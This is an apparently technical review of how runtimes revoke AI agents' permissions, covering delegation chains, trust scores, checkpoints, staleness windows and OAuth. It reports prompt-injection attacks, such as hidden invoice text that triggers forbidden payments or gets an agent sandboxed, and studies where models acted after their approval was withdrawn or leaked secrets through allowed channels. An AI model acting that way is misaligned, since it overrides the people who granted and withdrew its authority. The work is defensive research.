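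These clean results were almost inevitable, since a system that never revokes will accept an old handle and one that checks epochs correctly will refuse it. Santos-Grueiro therefore describes the six-case write test as a conformance check, which confirms that the code does what the design specifies. The samples are also small, and the paper treats repeated runs of one task as a check on reproducibility, not as independent evidence. The tests don't show how often an agent doing ordinary work would try to use a capability it had finished with.

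The paper's tests on real software suggest that forbidden actions may be uncommon when nobody is attacking. On 14 tasks in established Python projects such as Flask and Requests, every system completed every task without a forbidden action, including the one with unrestricted access. In 17 scenarios that deliberately placed tempting forbidden resources within reach, agents with unrestricted access committed a violation in every run, those with a fixed list of allowed tools in 82% of runs, and those running under PORTICO in none.

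PORTICO's result of zero violations also needs careful interpretation, because in the main experiments the gate and the scorer use the same contract. The result shows that the gate enforced the contract, whether or not the contract was any good. When Santos-Grueiro altered the timeout contract so that the agent could obtain the packaging notes, the gate allowed the forbidden read. The late-reuse tests are better protected from this circularity because they were scored using separate files that the gate never reads.

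### The cost of closing too early

Across five runs each of 37 tasks, most of which needed access beyond the starting permissions, PORTICO completed 87% and the looser systems 97%. A version of PORTICO that couldn't grant anything new completed 21%, so granting access on request recovers most of the completions lost to strict starting permissions. The looser systems strayed outside the contract in 8 or 9% of runs, and PORTICO never did.

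Revocation does more harm when the contract ends a grant too soon. In 42 pairings of a real-project contract with a model, PORTICO completed 31 and the version that never revokes completed all 42. Santos-Grueiro attributes the gap to contracts that closed early, contracts with no trusted way to reopen a grant, and models that didn't ask for a new one. Many companies would turn revocation off rather than fail about a quarter of the tasks that an otherwise similar system completes.

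The suggested repairs are to add a trusted event that reopens access, or to split the subtask so that the grant closes later. The trusted event could be a person clicking "approve", but Surapani and colleagues warn that frequent requests for reapproval tire people out, and tired people choose broad options such as "remember my approval", which bring back lingering authority. An event from the orchestrator avoids this problem, so it is the better choice wherever the workflow has recognisable stages.

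A refusal also does less damage if the agent has an approved alternative. In Santos-Grueiro's second paper, three strong models had to fix bugs and publish the result, but partway through they lost approval to publish to the live version, without notice. After the service refused, the agents published to a separately approved test version in 11 of 12 runs and stopped in the other. The instructions had named that fallback in advance, which takes one sentence.

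Someone also has to write the contracts. Eight templates covered all 70 of the PORTICO paper's tasks, but Santos-Grueiro didn't measure how long contracts take to write or review. Most of the results come from Qwen3-Coder 30B, a fairly small model. Three stronger models, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8, each did equally well with and without revocation, though on only three tasks.

### AgentCap's tokens and trust score

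AgentCap, the gate from Suresh and Gao (November 2026), instead makes each grant very short-lived. The agent needs a new signed token for every tool call, and the payment token in the sample banking policy lasts 30 seconds.

Seven conditions must hold before the policy engine issues a token. The engine must not have sandboxed the agent (cut it off from its tools). The tool must be in the policy's catalogue, the policy must allow the declared purpose for that tool, and protected details such as a payment's recipient must come from a trusted source. The agent must have a high enough trust score and already hold valid tokens for any prerequisites. For example, a payment requires a valid token for reading the balance. The new token must not complete a forbidden combination, such as access to private data and a way to send it out. The model declares the purpose, but as in PORTICO, this only selects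 among permissions already in the policy.

After a token expires, the agent may still be able to get another one, because none of the seven conditions depends on whether the subtask is over. Once the invoice agent has paid invoice 12, it can request a token for a second payment to the same supplier for the same declared purpose, and the engine will issue it if the other conditions hold. PORTICO would refuse until a trusted event opened a new grant.

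AgentCap's revocation depends on the agent's conduct instead. Each agent has a trust score *t* between 0 and 1, which starts at 0.8. After a normal call the score moves up by a hundredth of its distance from 1:

t′ = t + 0.01 × (1 − t)

After an anomaly it loses 30% of its value:

t′ = 0.7 × t

An anomaly is either a call that the gate refused or a completed call that the surrounding system marks as abnormal. Three anomalies in a row lower the score from 0.8 to 0.56, then 0.39, then 0.27. After the second, the agent loses its permission to write. After the third, AgentCap revokes everything and sandboxes the agent.

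Suresh and Gao used two collections of prompt-injection attacks: AgentDojo, with 949 attacked tasks in simulated banking, travel, chat and office settings, and InjecAgent, with 1,054 attacked cases.

| Collection and model | Attack success, without → with AgentCap | User's task completed under attack, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% → 5.1% | 73.6% → 74.9% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% → 0% | 75.7% → 75.0% |
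| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% → 8.6% | 74.1% → 62.2% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% → 0% | 73.0% → 65.4% |

AgentCap lowered the completion rate by 3 to 12 percentage points on tasks with no attack. The attacks that still worked on GPT-4o either targeted only the model's written output, which a gate on tools can't check, or used a detail that the policy had left unprotected.

These are good results for the rules on issuing tokens, but they provide little evidence about revocation. Both collections test whether an injected instruction can get a forbidden call through. No task withdraws a permission halfway or has a subtask whose end should make an allowed call forbidden, so a gate that never revoked anything could score just as well. Suresh and Gao's five additional scenarios cover topics such as delegation and forbidden combinations. For revocation, their code tests check only that the function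 works when called.

The usual benchmarks may not detect the problem. Santos-Grueiro took three customer-service tasks from the τ-bench benchmark and withdrew the customer's approval just before the agent changed the account. Four of the five models made the unauthorised change in every run, and the benchmark's scorer gave them full marks because it compares only the final state of the database. Zhou and Zhang regard AgentDojo as a starting point for better tests. They propose environments that change grants during a task and record the agent's unused permissions, since an agent can complete a task while holding more access than it needs.

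### When the wrong events lower the score

In AgentCap, every refused call lowers the agent's trust score, so an attacker can lower it on purpose, whether or not the agent is dangerous. For example, a supplier could hide text in an invoice that makes the invoice agent request three forbidden payments. The supplier gets no money, but the agent is sandboxed and the remaining invoices go unpaid. Suresh and Gao see the falling score as a benefit because it exposes an agent that is probing for gaps in the policy while it probes. This is a reasonable view if the attacker wants money, but an attacker who wants disruption can cause it with one doctored invoice.

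Innocent errors can do the same, and the sample banking policy makes this easy because it requires a score of at least 0.8 for a payment, which is also the starting score. Suppose the invoice agent copies one account number wrongly and the gate refuses the call. The score drops to 0.56, and the agent would need about 79 normal calls to get back to 0.8. The gate therefore refuses the next payment, even though it is valid, and this refusal counts as another anomaly. If the agent opens the next invoice and its purchase order and tries to pay again, the third refusal brings the score below 0.3, and AgentCap sandboxes the agent because of one copying error.

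Suresh and Gao varied the starting score, thresholds and rates across 23 settings. It took between one and ten anomalies to trigger sandboxing, and no setting blocked a legitimate request. But each trial included only one legitimate request, so the test can't show how an honest agent that makes occasional errors would fare over a long run. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026) proposes revoking all of an agent's capabilities when its score falls below 0.4, but it doesn't test that choice of threshold.

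Networks of connected vehicles have a similar problem, because cars rate one another's reports and a burst of bad ratings could expel an honest car. In *IPEK* (2026), the central authority revokes a vehicle only after its score has stayed below the threshold for several consecutive rounds, and a single good round resets the count. This slows the reaction to malicious vehicles. An agent that can pay $5,000 every few seconds could pay out a lot of money during such a delay. For the invoice agent, it would be better to stop counting refusals caused by the low score itself, and to suspend payments when the score falls until a person has looked at the log.

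## Revoking authority that has been passed to other agents

Suspending the invoice agent's payments does little good if its two sub-agents keep paying suppliers. Delegation means passing a capability from one agent, the parent, to another, the child, which may become a parent in turn. Revoking the parent's capability should normally also revoke every capability delegated from it, at all levels below. To do that, the runtime has to control what each child receives and record where it came from.

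### The attenuation rule

A child's capability may match its parent's or be narrower, but never wider. Otherwise a hijacked agent with a $5,000 payment limit could start a sub-agent with no limit and pay through that. Suresh and Gao write this attenuation rule as five conditions. A token in AgentCap names an action *a* and a resource *r*, allows *b* calls and expires at time *e*. It also has a remaining depth *d*, the number of further links that the chain may have below its holder. A child's token, with primed values, is valid only if

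a′ = a, r′ = r, b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e, d′ < d

Suppose the invoice agent holds a payment token with ten calls, ten minutes left and a depth of 3. It can give a sub-agent a token with five calls, five minutes and a depth of 2. That sub-agent can delegate to another at depth 1, which can delegate to a last one at depth 0. The depth is a whole number that falls at every link and can't go below zero, so every chain must end, and this one has at most three links. The check at each link compares only a parent token with its child, but all five conditions carry over along the chain, so the last token is no wider than the first. In Suresh and Gao's tests, AgentCap refused all nine attempts to widen a delegated token or use it in an unrelated session.

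The rule limits the length of a delegation chain, but not how many sub-agents each agent can delegate to. The invoice agent could still give all ten calls to each of a hundred sub-agents. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) therefore also requires that the sub-agents' budgets add up to no more than the parent has left.

Because AgentCap keeps the action and resource fixed, its gate only has to check that they are equal. But the invoice agent can't use this rule to give a sub-agent access to invoices 21 to 30 alone. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, allows narrower resources and has the infrastructure work out what the child gets:

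child's scope = parent's scope ⊓ scope of the child's role

The operator ⊓ keeps only the resources, actions and data classes that appear on both sides, and combines the prohibitions from both. If the parent may read invoices and pay suppliers, and the role allows reading invoices and sending email, the child may only read invoices. Budget ceilings cannot rise along the chain, and the parent's past consumption counts against the child's budget. Muruaga proves that under these rules a compromised child cannot reach more than its parent could. The code gave the expected answer in all 99 test scenarios, with chains of two to eight links.

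Bucci, Caballero and colleagues argue in *Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a draft for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, that limits on further delegation make systems less secure. An agent that can't delegate can instead share its secret or relay other agents' requests, and the log then records the wrong agent. AgentCap's gateway prevents simple sharing by checking that the agent presenting a token is the one named in it. But a sub-agent at depth 0 can still make a payment at another agent's request. A depth limit keeps delegation chains short enough to check, but it doesn't control who influences the last agent.

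### Marking descendants or checking the chain

When someone revokes a capability, the runtime can apply the revocation to its descendants immediately, or check for it when a descendant next makes a call.

Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *DelegateGuard*, describe a gate that keeps all capabilities in a table. Each row records the holder, what the capability allows, its parent capability, the remaining depth and whether it is still active. The gate has four operations:

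- **MINTROOT** creates the first capability from the user's task, using trusted code.
- **DELEGATE** creates a child capability if the parent is active, has depth left and covers everything the child would get.
- **REVOKE** marks a capability and all its descendants as revoked.
- **AUTHORIZE** allows or refuses a proposed action and logs the decision.

AgentCap instead uses a chain of signed tokens. When a sub-agent makes a call, the gateway follows the chain from the sub-agent's token to the original one that the policy engine issued. It checks each token's signature, whether the token follows the attenuation rule, and whether anyone has revoked it. Revoking the invoice agent's token therefore also stops both sub-agents, as with Ratify's certificates.

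Marking every descendant as revoked takes more work at revocation, since the runtime must update 3,000 rows for 3,000 descendants, but each later call could then need only one lookup. Checking the chain makes revocation a single update but adds work to each call. In AgentCap, verification took a median of 80 microseconds for one token and 151 for a three-level chain. DelegateGuard made decisions in 1 to 2 microseconds because it compares table entries and verifies no signatures. Both times are negligible next to a model call, so speed is a poor reason to choose one method over the other.

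If the runtime revokes authority by marking each descendant's row, it can miss a new child that a sub-agent creates during the process, and a crash partway through leaves some descendants active. Having the gate check the delegation chain on each request avoids both problems but requires the records of every ancestor. If the runtime has deleted one to save space, the gate must either refuse legitimate work or accept a chain it can't verify.

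DelegateGuard both marks descendants as revoked and checks the chain of ancestors. AUTHORIZE refuses an action if any ancestor is revoked, even when the child's own row is still active. Tran-Truong and colleagues include this check because a worker may wake from a queue after someone has cancelled the parent's task. With this check, the marks are mainly useful for showing an administrator who has lost access. A runtime that uses only one method should check the chain, because chains of agents are short and therefore quick to check.

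### How DelegateGuard performed

Tran-Truong and colleagues tested DelegateGuard on five office workflows, such as summarising a contract or reviewing code. They created 45 attacks by hiding malicious instructions in a tool's output, shared memory or a message from another agent. The instructions aimed to send data outside, give a child agent extra authority or act after a revocation. Each attack was paired with a legitimate action. DelegateGuard blocked all 45 attacks and allowed all 45 legitimate actions, but every attack broke an explicit rule, so any correct implementation would get this result.

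Two small open models then chose the actions themselves. Qwen2.5-7B proposed the action the attacker wanted in 42 of the 45 attacks and Llama-3.2-3B in 44, and the gate blocked all of these proposals. In longer conversations, where Qwen could revise its plan after a refusal, data leaked in 38 of 45 attacked runs without the gate and in 9 with it. All nine leaks occurred in code review, where the legitimate destination is a public comment. The gate checks only whether an agent may post there, so it can't stop the agent from including a secret in the comment.

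The most relevant test for revocation cancelled the parent's task and then had the worker try an action it was normally allowed to take. A fixed list of allowed destinations let all five attempts through, while DelegateGuard refused all five. After the researchers weakened the policy by adding one outside web address to the original grant, 30 of the 45 attacks succeeded, but the other 15, which tried to act after a revocation, still failed.

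These results show that the code applies its revocation rule to agents that share one table. The prototype has no expiry times, so a capability that nobody revokes stays active indefinitely.

### Four hard cases

Another design, from Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, represents each delegation as an arrow from parent to child and revokes single arrows. An agent keeps its authority as long as some path of arrows still leads to it from a trusted starting point, such as the company. If G is the whole graph and e the revoked arrow, the agents that should lose authority are

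reach(G) − reach(G without e)

where reach(G) is the set of agents connected to a starting point.

| Case | DelegateGuard | AgentCap | VERA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child also holds an independent grant | Keeps it, as a separate row with its own ancestors | Keeps it, as a separate token with its own chain | Stays authorised through the other path |
| Parent has exited | No rule; the child's capability stays active until someone revokes it | No rule; the child's token expires no later than the parent's | No rule; the delegation stays valid until someone revokes it |
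| Two parents delegate to one child | Child holds two capabilities and loses only the revoked one | Child holds two tokens and loses only the revoked one | Child stays authorised while one delegation remains |
| Child in another organisation's system | No rule; the gate sees only calls that pass through it | Left to future work | Other organisations can verify a signed revocation, but the design doesn't deliver it to them |

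For independent grants and shared children, the DelegateGuard and AgentCap entries follow from their rules. Neither paper tests those cases.

Suppose the finance manager had separately allowed one sub-agent to pay utility bills from the same bank account. Revoking the invoice agent's payment capability leaves that permission in place, which is correct if she distrusts only the invoice run. If she distrusts everything that can reach the account, she has to revoke access at the account itself, for example by raising its epoch.

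A list of each agent's current permissions isn't enough for a runtime to revoke delegated authority correctly. *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) compares two histories in which every agent has the same access now. In one, an agent depends entirely on a grant through its manager, while in the other it also has a direct grant from the organisation. Revoking the manager's grant should stop the agent only in the first history. With N agents, at least 2^(N(N−1)/2) different histories can look identical, which is 8 for three agents and about 35 trillion for ten. Telling them apart for ten agents takes only 45 bits, though, so the runtime can solve the problem by storing each grant with its grantor, which takes little space.

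Language models shouldn't make this decision from a summary. Choi and colleagues gave four open-weight models 16 pairs of such histories and counted a pair as correct only if both answers were right. With a 256-token extract of events, the models got 0 to 2 pairs right. When a trusted system also supplied the current decision, they got 15 or 16 right.

An independent grant can also let work continue that should have stopped. If the sub-agent queued a supplier payment under the revoked capability, the payment shouldn't go out merely because a separate grant still lets the agent pay utility bills. Zhu and Wang's design for long-running agents lets such work continue only if the runtime explicitly moves it to a current grant that is sufficient by itself.

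The invoice agent may finish or crash while a sub-agent still has five invoices to pay. Ending the invoice agent's process or cancelling its task doesn't revoke the sub-agent's capability. In Zhu and Wang's tests, an action that an agent had already scheduled still went through in both runs that only cancelled the task. It failed when the system revoked the grant and the service receiving the action also refused actions under that grant.

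The production system in *xChk* (2026) is stricter. Deleting a parent agent revokes all its descendants and their API keys, and a descendant can recover only with a new line of authority from a separately verified person. This is a sensible default for the invoice agent, since its sub-agents have no purpose outside its task. If a sub-agent has to keep running after the task, the runtime can issue it a new capability directly, before the parent exits.

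Suppose an invoice agent and a payroll agent both use a specialist that fills in bank forms and passes them to a filing agent. The finance manager then withdraws the invoice agent's delegation. A runtime that revokes every agent below the invoice agent in the delegation tree would stop both the specialist and the filing agent, even though the payroll agent still needs them.

Liu and colleagues measured this with LangGraph, a framework for building agent workflows. They ran 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times each, and in 13 combinations some agent had more than one parent. In 320 test withdrawals where another parent remained, following the tree stopped the shared agent every time and VERA never did. They chose these workflows themselves, so the 13 combinations are weak evidence of how common sharing is. In code from 28 independent applications, 31 of 47 workflow graphs had a step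 with several predecessors, although a predecessor in a workflow doesn't always delegate authority.

Capability tables mostly avoid cutting off access that an agent also received from another source, because they revoke individual capabilities rather than whole agents. The problem can still occur one delegation further down. Suppose a specialist agent holds capabilities for the same resource from an invoice agent and a payroll agent, and derives a filing agent's capability from the invoice agent's. If the invoice agent's capability is revoked, the filing agent loses access while the specialist keeps its own through payroll's capability. The specialist then has to delegate again from payroll's capability to restore the filing agent's access.

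Graph-based systems can fail to revoke a specialist's authority when someone withdraws both parents' delegations at once. If the runtime checks each withdrawal separately, it finds each time that the other parent still supports the specialist, so it revokes nothing. On random graphs, checking withdrawals separately missed at least one agent in about 21% of batches. The runtime has to remove both delegations from the graph before it looks for surviving paths. VERA's rule also assumes that either parent's approval is enough, but a payment that needs both approvals should stop when one is withdrawn.

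**Another organisation.** The invoice agent might delegate to an agent at an outside accounting firm. Revocation that stops at the company's boundary won't reach any authority the firm's agent has passed on. In Liu and colleagues' tests, it missed at least one agent in each of the 880 withdrawals that should have affected an agent in another organisation. Under VERA, each organisation signs its delegations and revocations, so the accounting firm can check them without asking a central server, though it still has to receive the revocation.

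If the protected resource belongs to the company, it can avoid depending on the firm by giving the outside agent a handle, so that every payment request goes through the company's gate. If the resource is on the firm's systems, a short lease is safer. Bucci and colleagues add that expiry dates let each side delete old revocation records, since nobody can use an expired delegation.

### Authority that returns from a checkpoint

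Agent runtimes often save a checkpoint, a copy of an agent's state, so that they can resume after a crash or go back and try another approach. Suppose the runtime saves the invoice agent at two o'clock, the finance manager revokes its payment capability at three, and the agent crashes at four. Restoring the two o'clock copy may bring back the revoked capability.

*Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 checkpoint systems. Some save the conversation and the workflow's progress, some save project files, and some save a whole virtual machine. None of them restores outside services such as a bank, and some restore different parts of the agent's own state separately. The resumed agent can therefore combine facts that were never true at the same time, such as a permission from two o'clock and a bank balance from four.

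Whether the permission works depends on where the runtime records it. In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an agent spends a single-use approval and is then restored to an earlier point. The restored agent held the approval again and had no memory of using it. A service that checked only the approval's signature accepted it in both trials, while a service that kept its own list of spent approvals refused it. Two trials are enough here because the signature stays valid after use. Zheng and colleagues propose a filter that compares calls after a restore with a log of earlier ones, but they haven't built it.

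The runtime should keep its grant table outside anything an agent's checkpoint can restore. A restored agent may then present its old handle, but the gate will look up the current record and refuse. Backups of the runtime need the same care, because restoring one can bring back grants that were revoked or used up. Zheng and colleagues cite a bug report for HashiCorp Vault, which stores passwords and keys, about a single-use token that reappeared after someone restored the database from a snapshot.

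*Agent libOS* deals with a related case, a fork, which starts a new agent process from a checkpoint. The new process receives only permissions that were in the checkpoint and that the source still holds, within any limit the host has set for the task:

fork's authority = saved authority ∩ current authority ∩ task limit

Suppose the two o'clock checkpoint included permission to read invoices, pay suppliers and read one supplier's contract. By four, the invoice agent has lost the payment and contract permissions and gained access to purchase orders. A fork from that checkpoint can then only read invoices. It has to request access to purchase orders because the checkpoint didn't include it.

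The runtime also drops expired grants and all grants with a use count, even valid ones, since copying the count would allow extra payments. It discards actions the model had requested but the runtime hadn't carried out when it saved the checkpoint, so an old payment request doesn't run in the new process.

When an agent that rewrites its own code goes back to an earlier version, it restores exactly the same files, so permissions attached to those files could return too. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, give every restored version a new identity number and attach permissions to that number instead of the files. Going back therefore doesn't restore spent budget or revoked grants. If a descendant was offline during the revocation, the gate refuses it at its next protected action.

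*Always-On Agents* found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of the 435 works it surveyed, and warns that recovery can restore a revoked permission.

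## How long a revoked capability keeps working

Even a runtime that tracks every delegated copy of a capability needs time to revoke it. Suppose the finance manager clicks "revoke" at 3:00:00. The runtime updates its table a second later, but a payment gate on another server doesn't receive the change until 3:00:04, so a sub-agent's last payment goes through at 3:00:03. The capability can keep working while the change propagates to whatever checks it. The staleness window, from the decision to revoke until the last successful use, is three seconds here.

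The company may care more about the number of operations than the number of seconds. If the three agents made four payments in those three seconds, the window was four payments long. The window doesn't include the hours before anybody noticed the break-in, and faster revocation can't shorten those hours.

A revoked capability that keeps working for one minute does little harm when the user is a person, who might click 60 times in that time. A program that makes 100 requests a second can make 6,000.

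### Permissions as cached copies

*The Bureaucracy of Speed*, a March 2026 paper by Vladyslav Parakhin of the identity company Okta, models this delay on processor caches. Each core of a processor keeps copies of parts of main memory in a small, fast cache. When one core changes a value, the other cores' copies become stale, and a coherence protocol governs how the change reaches those cores. A credential is also a copy of a permission, made when the issuer granted it. Revocation changes the issuer's record, but agents may keep using their copies.

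Parakhin matches the four states of MESI, a standard hardware protocol, to states of a capability. "Modified" means that the holder may delegate the capability, "exclusive" that it has a single holder, "shared" that several agents hold it, and "invalid" that it has been revoked. The in-between states, such as "revocation sent, confirmation pending", are more useful because the unauthorised operations happen during them. A model that treats revocation as a single step omits these states. The match with MESI is partly an analogy, since MESI has no expiry dates or use counts, but the limits on unauthorised operations don't depend on the match.

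Those limits follow from simple arithmetic. Let *v* be the number of operations an agent makes per unit of time. The last two columns come from a simulated sales agent that makes 100 operations in each unit of time, or tick:

| How the agent loses access | Most operations possible after revocation | Setting in the sales test | Unauthorised operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| The issuer pushes the revocation out | *v* × network delay | Delay of 5 ticks | 500 |
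| The agent's side checks with the issuer at intervals | *v* × (network delay + check interval) | 1 + 23 ticks | 2,400 |
| A lease runs out | *v* × lifetime of the lease | 60 ticks | 6,000 |
| A use count runs out | *n*, the use count | *n* = 50 | 50 |

Speed appears in every limit except the last. The proof for the use count goes like this:

1. The issuer grants a capability good for *n* operations.
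2. When the issuer revokes it, the agent has already used *k* of them, where *k* is between 0 and *n*.
3. The agent can therefore make at most *n* − *k* more operations.
4. It then has to ask the issuer for a new batch. The issuer has recorded the revocation, so it refuses.
5. The number of unauthorised operations is at most *n* − *k*, which is never more than *n*.

With a use count, a faster agent reaches the limit sooner but can't exceed it. Suppose a customer-support agent looks up two records a second. After a revocation, a five-minute lease could let it read another 600 records, while a use count of 10 would let it read at most 10.

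A slow agent can keep using a revoked capability for longer under a use count than under a lease. An agent that makes one lookup an hour could keep using a count of 10 for ten hours, long after a five-minute lease would have expired. Designers usually combine the two limits, which covers both fast and slow agents.

### What the simulation adds

Parakhin tested the four methods in a simulator where a tick can represent any length of time. In the sales test, the issuer revokes the capability at the start. All ten runs gave identical results because nothing in the test is random. The exact match with the formulas therefore shows that the program implements them correctly, but it is little evidence about real networks. The figure of 2,400 also assumes a network delay of one tick, while the paper's list of settings gives five, which would make the figure 2,800.

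The 120-fold gap between the lease and the use count depends on the settings, since a lease of half a tick would also have allowed 50 operations. The advantage of the use count is that setting it doesn't require knowing the agent's speed in advance.

Two other scenarios include random behaviour. In the banking scenario, ten agents work in a delegation chain three levels deep, each acts with a probability of one half per tick, and the revocation comes at tick 100. In the anomaly scenario, an agent suddenly starts making 12 operations a tick, and the system revokes its capability automatically once its trust score falls below 0.4. The average numbers of unauthorised operations were:

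| Method | Banking | Anomaly |
|---|---|---|
| Pushed revocation | 14.9 | 108.0 |
| Checks at intervals | 35.3 | 10.8 |
| Lease | 29.9 | 2,950.8 |
| Use count | 32.3 | 16.0 |

The banking results are similar because the agents are slow. The lease also benefited from having only 20 of its 120 ticks left when the revocation came. Results for the use count varied most from run to run, and the slowest agents kept their access for 37 ticks on average, compared with 10 for a pushed revocation.

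In the anomaly scenario the lease lasts 3,000 ticks but the simulation only 300, so the agent never lost access under the lease. Parakhin reports that the use count cut unauthorised operations 184-fold compared with the lease, but the ratio would have been larger in a longer simulation. Periodic checks did best, because the agent happened to check within about two ticks of the revocation, while a pushed revocation took ten ticks to arrive. No method did best in every scenario. The use count never allowed far more unauthorised operations than the best method, except in the banking scenario, where it allowed about twice as many as a pushed revocation.

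### How far the use-count limit holds

All of this evidence comes from simulations of one to ten agents, with no real network, service or language model. The proof is sound, but it applies only to runtimes that meet its conditions.

The use count belongs in the gate, where the agent can't change it, because a hijacked agent could ignore a count it kept itself. But if the gate looks up the count in the runtime's table on every call, it can check in the same lookup whether the grant is still live and refuse the first call after the revocation. A use count therefore helps most when the count and the record of revocations are kept in different places, as when an outside service can count calls but learns of revocations late.

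Parallel copies also multiply the limit, as with the three agents that could make 15 payments, each with a count of five. The runtime can prevent this by dividing one count among the copies or having them share one counter.

A small count also slows a fast agent. Parakhin's overhead figures, 2% for a count of 50 and 10% for a count of 10, are the share of operations that need a renewal, not the time lost. The sales agent uses up 50 operations in half a tick, so if each renewal takes one tick, as the estimate assumes, it spends two-thirds of its time waiting. To keep working at full speed, it would have to fetch batches early and hold at least 100 spare operations, the number it performs during one renewal. The limit then depends on the agent's speed again. Renewals hardly slow the invoice agent, because a renewal inside the runtime takes far less time than the model call before each payment.

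Finally, the limit applies to the number of operations, not the harm they do. Parakhin acknowledges that a hijacked agent could choose the *n* most damaging operations. A limit of 10 might be cautious for looking up customer records but reckless for deleting databases, so the runtime needs a different limit for each kind of tool unless it measures harm directly.

### Calls already in progress

The formulas treat each operation as instantaneous, but a real call can start before a revocation and take effect after it. Suppose the gate approves a payment, the finance manager revokes the capability a tenth of a second later, and the request reaches the bank a tenth of a second after that. The gate's approval was correct when given, but the payment goes out without permission.

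According to Santos-Grueiro, runtimes such as PORTICO can recheck a capability immediately before the effect, or they can put revocations and effects in a single order, so that a revocation recorded first always blocks the effect. A recheck still leaves a small gap unless the check and the effect form one indivisible step.

Santos-Grueiro tested revocation with two separate services, one recording approvals and one holding support tickets. A program that rechecked the approval before sending its change caught every revocation that came before the recheck. When the revocation came just after the recheck, the change went through in all 15 runs. Checking the ticket's version number didn't help, because withdrawing an approval doesn't change the ticket.

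If one service stores both the approvals and the data, it can check the approval in the same database transaction as the change. If they are in separate services, the approval service can issue a single-use permit for one exact change, which the data service uses up in the same transaction as the change. In all 15 runs, this refused changes whose approvals were revoked late. But the permit is a short lease, so if someone revokes the approval after the permit is issued, the change can still succeed until the permit's expiry time plus a small allowance for clock differences between the services.

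The permit's lifetime can be very short. With 16 workers and the services on two cloud machines, about 97% of changes to separate tickets finished within 100 milliseconds, and all of them within 300. The checking software added less than a millisecond on average to a process that took around 50 milliseconds. But Santos-Grueiro kept both machines in one data-centre zone and tested revocation during a permit's lifetime only in simulated time. *CONTINUITY* (2026) describes a similar check at the point of effect and warns that its prototype runs entirely in one computer's memory, while real providers have their own rules for simultaneous requests and partial failures.

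A bank may offer no way to combine the company's revocation check with the payment. The runtime can still do its last check as it sends the request, which shortens the gap to the time the request takes to reach the bank.

Human approval can make the gap much longer, because a call may wait minutes for someone to click. LangChain, a framework for building agents, shows a pending call to a person and runs it once they approve, without checking again whether the facts behind it have changed. In 23 runs where those facts changed during the pause, all 28 pending writes went through without valid authority. With an added check in the tool and the ticket service, none did. Telling the model about the change wouldn't have helped, because the model gets no turn between the approval and the write.

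A stop button doesn't close the gap either. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) explains that a runtime which checks for a stop once per step can let another tool start after the stop. Checking before every tool start prevents this but takes more checks. Tools that are already running are harder to stop, as a November comparison of agent software in *Airlock* (2026) shows:

- OpenAI's Agents SDK cancels asynchronous tools the next time they pause to wait for something, but doesn't stop synchronous ones, which run straight through.
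- AutoGen, from Microsoft, cancels asynchronous tools and kills running code, but lets synchronous tools finish.
- CrewAI has no cancel function, only limits on time and on the number of iterations.
- A2A, a protocol for communication between agents, attempts to cancel a task but doesn't guarantee success.

The finance manager therefore needs the gate to revoke the capability and the runtime to stop the agent. Engineers testing this should order events by sequence number, as *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* recommends, because two events can have the same timestamp. In one of its tests, requests that arrived in the same millisecond as the stop counted as late. It also suggests repeating the tests most prone to timing errors thirty times, since these errors may be intermittent.

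### Knowing when the window has closed

The finance manager also has to know when payments have stopped. Cancelling the task, ending the process and revoking the token don't guarantee that they have. Zhu and Wang describe a case where all three have happened, but a queue has already accepted a message that a worker elsewhere can still turn into a payment.

The protocol closes the window in which a revoked capability still works in two stages. The runtime first retires the old epoch, so that nobody can obtain new authority under it. Each outside service then sets up its own barrier and refuses anything that arrives later under the old epoch. A payment that reaches the bank after the runtime's change but before the bank's barrier still counts as accepted, and the bank has to report it. The window closes at a different moment for each service.

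Asking every service whether it has work left can miss a message in transit. One service may report an empty outgoing queue just before it sends a payment message, and another may report an empty incoming queue just before that message arrives. Both reports are true, but the payment is still on its way. Zhu and Wang solve this by giving each message between services a unique number and requiring a record of what happened to each one.

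The protocol can return three answers: the revoked capability can no longer cause an effect, it still can, or its status is unknown. If a service doesn't reply, the status stays unknown however long the runtime waits. Reporting that uncertainty is better than reporting success after a timeout, because the manager can then phone the bank to check. All 17 scripted test cases gave the expected result, but none involved a real provider. The guarantee also covers only services and message channels registered in advance.

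### What revocation cannot reach

Revoking read access doesn't remove what an agent has already read. If the finance manager withdraws access to a supplier's contract, any prices the agent has read remain in its context. The agent can put them in an email or a payment reference using any capability it still holds, so the harm may come long after the last successful read.

The runtime can delete the text from the context or replace the agent with a new one. It also has to find any summary that the agent passed to a sub-agent or saved to a file. When the manager suspects a hijacking, the runtime should suspend both the capabilities that read data and those that send it out.

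Revocation doesn't undo completed operations either. The payment that went through at 3:00:03 has left the company's account, and the company has to ask the bank or the supplier to return it. The runtime can list every operation that succeeded between the decision to revoke and the end of the window, so the manager knows which ones to try to reverse.

### How identity systems shorten the window

Agents often reach outside services through OAuth, a standard under which an authorisation server issues tokens that let one program use an account held at another service. OAuth's revocation standard, RFC 7009, lets a program ask that server to cancel a token. The server then updates its own record, but a service that checks signed tokens offline doesn't consult that record and can keep accepting the token until it expires.

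*Authorization revocation* (Chen and Su, 2026), an individual proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, lists more gaps. RFC 7009 cancels one token at a time, so no single request can revoke everything an agent holds. Tokens that the agent has passed to sub-agents stay valid. The server's "OK" reply doesn't confirm what it revoked.

OAuth also has an introspection standard that lets a service check with the authorisation server whether a token is still active. If the service checks on every call, a revoked token keeps working only for roughly the network delay, but each call needs an extra round trip. The service can save time by caching the answer, but if it caches it for a minute, an agent making two calls a second can get about 120 calls through after a revocation.

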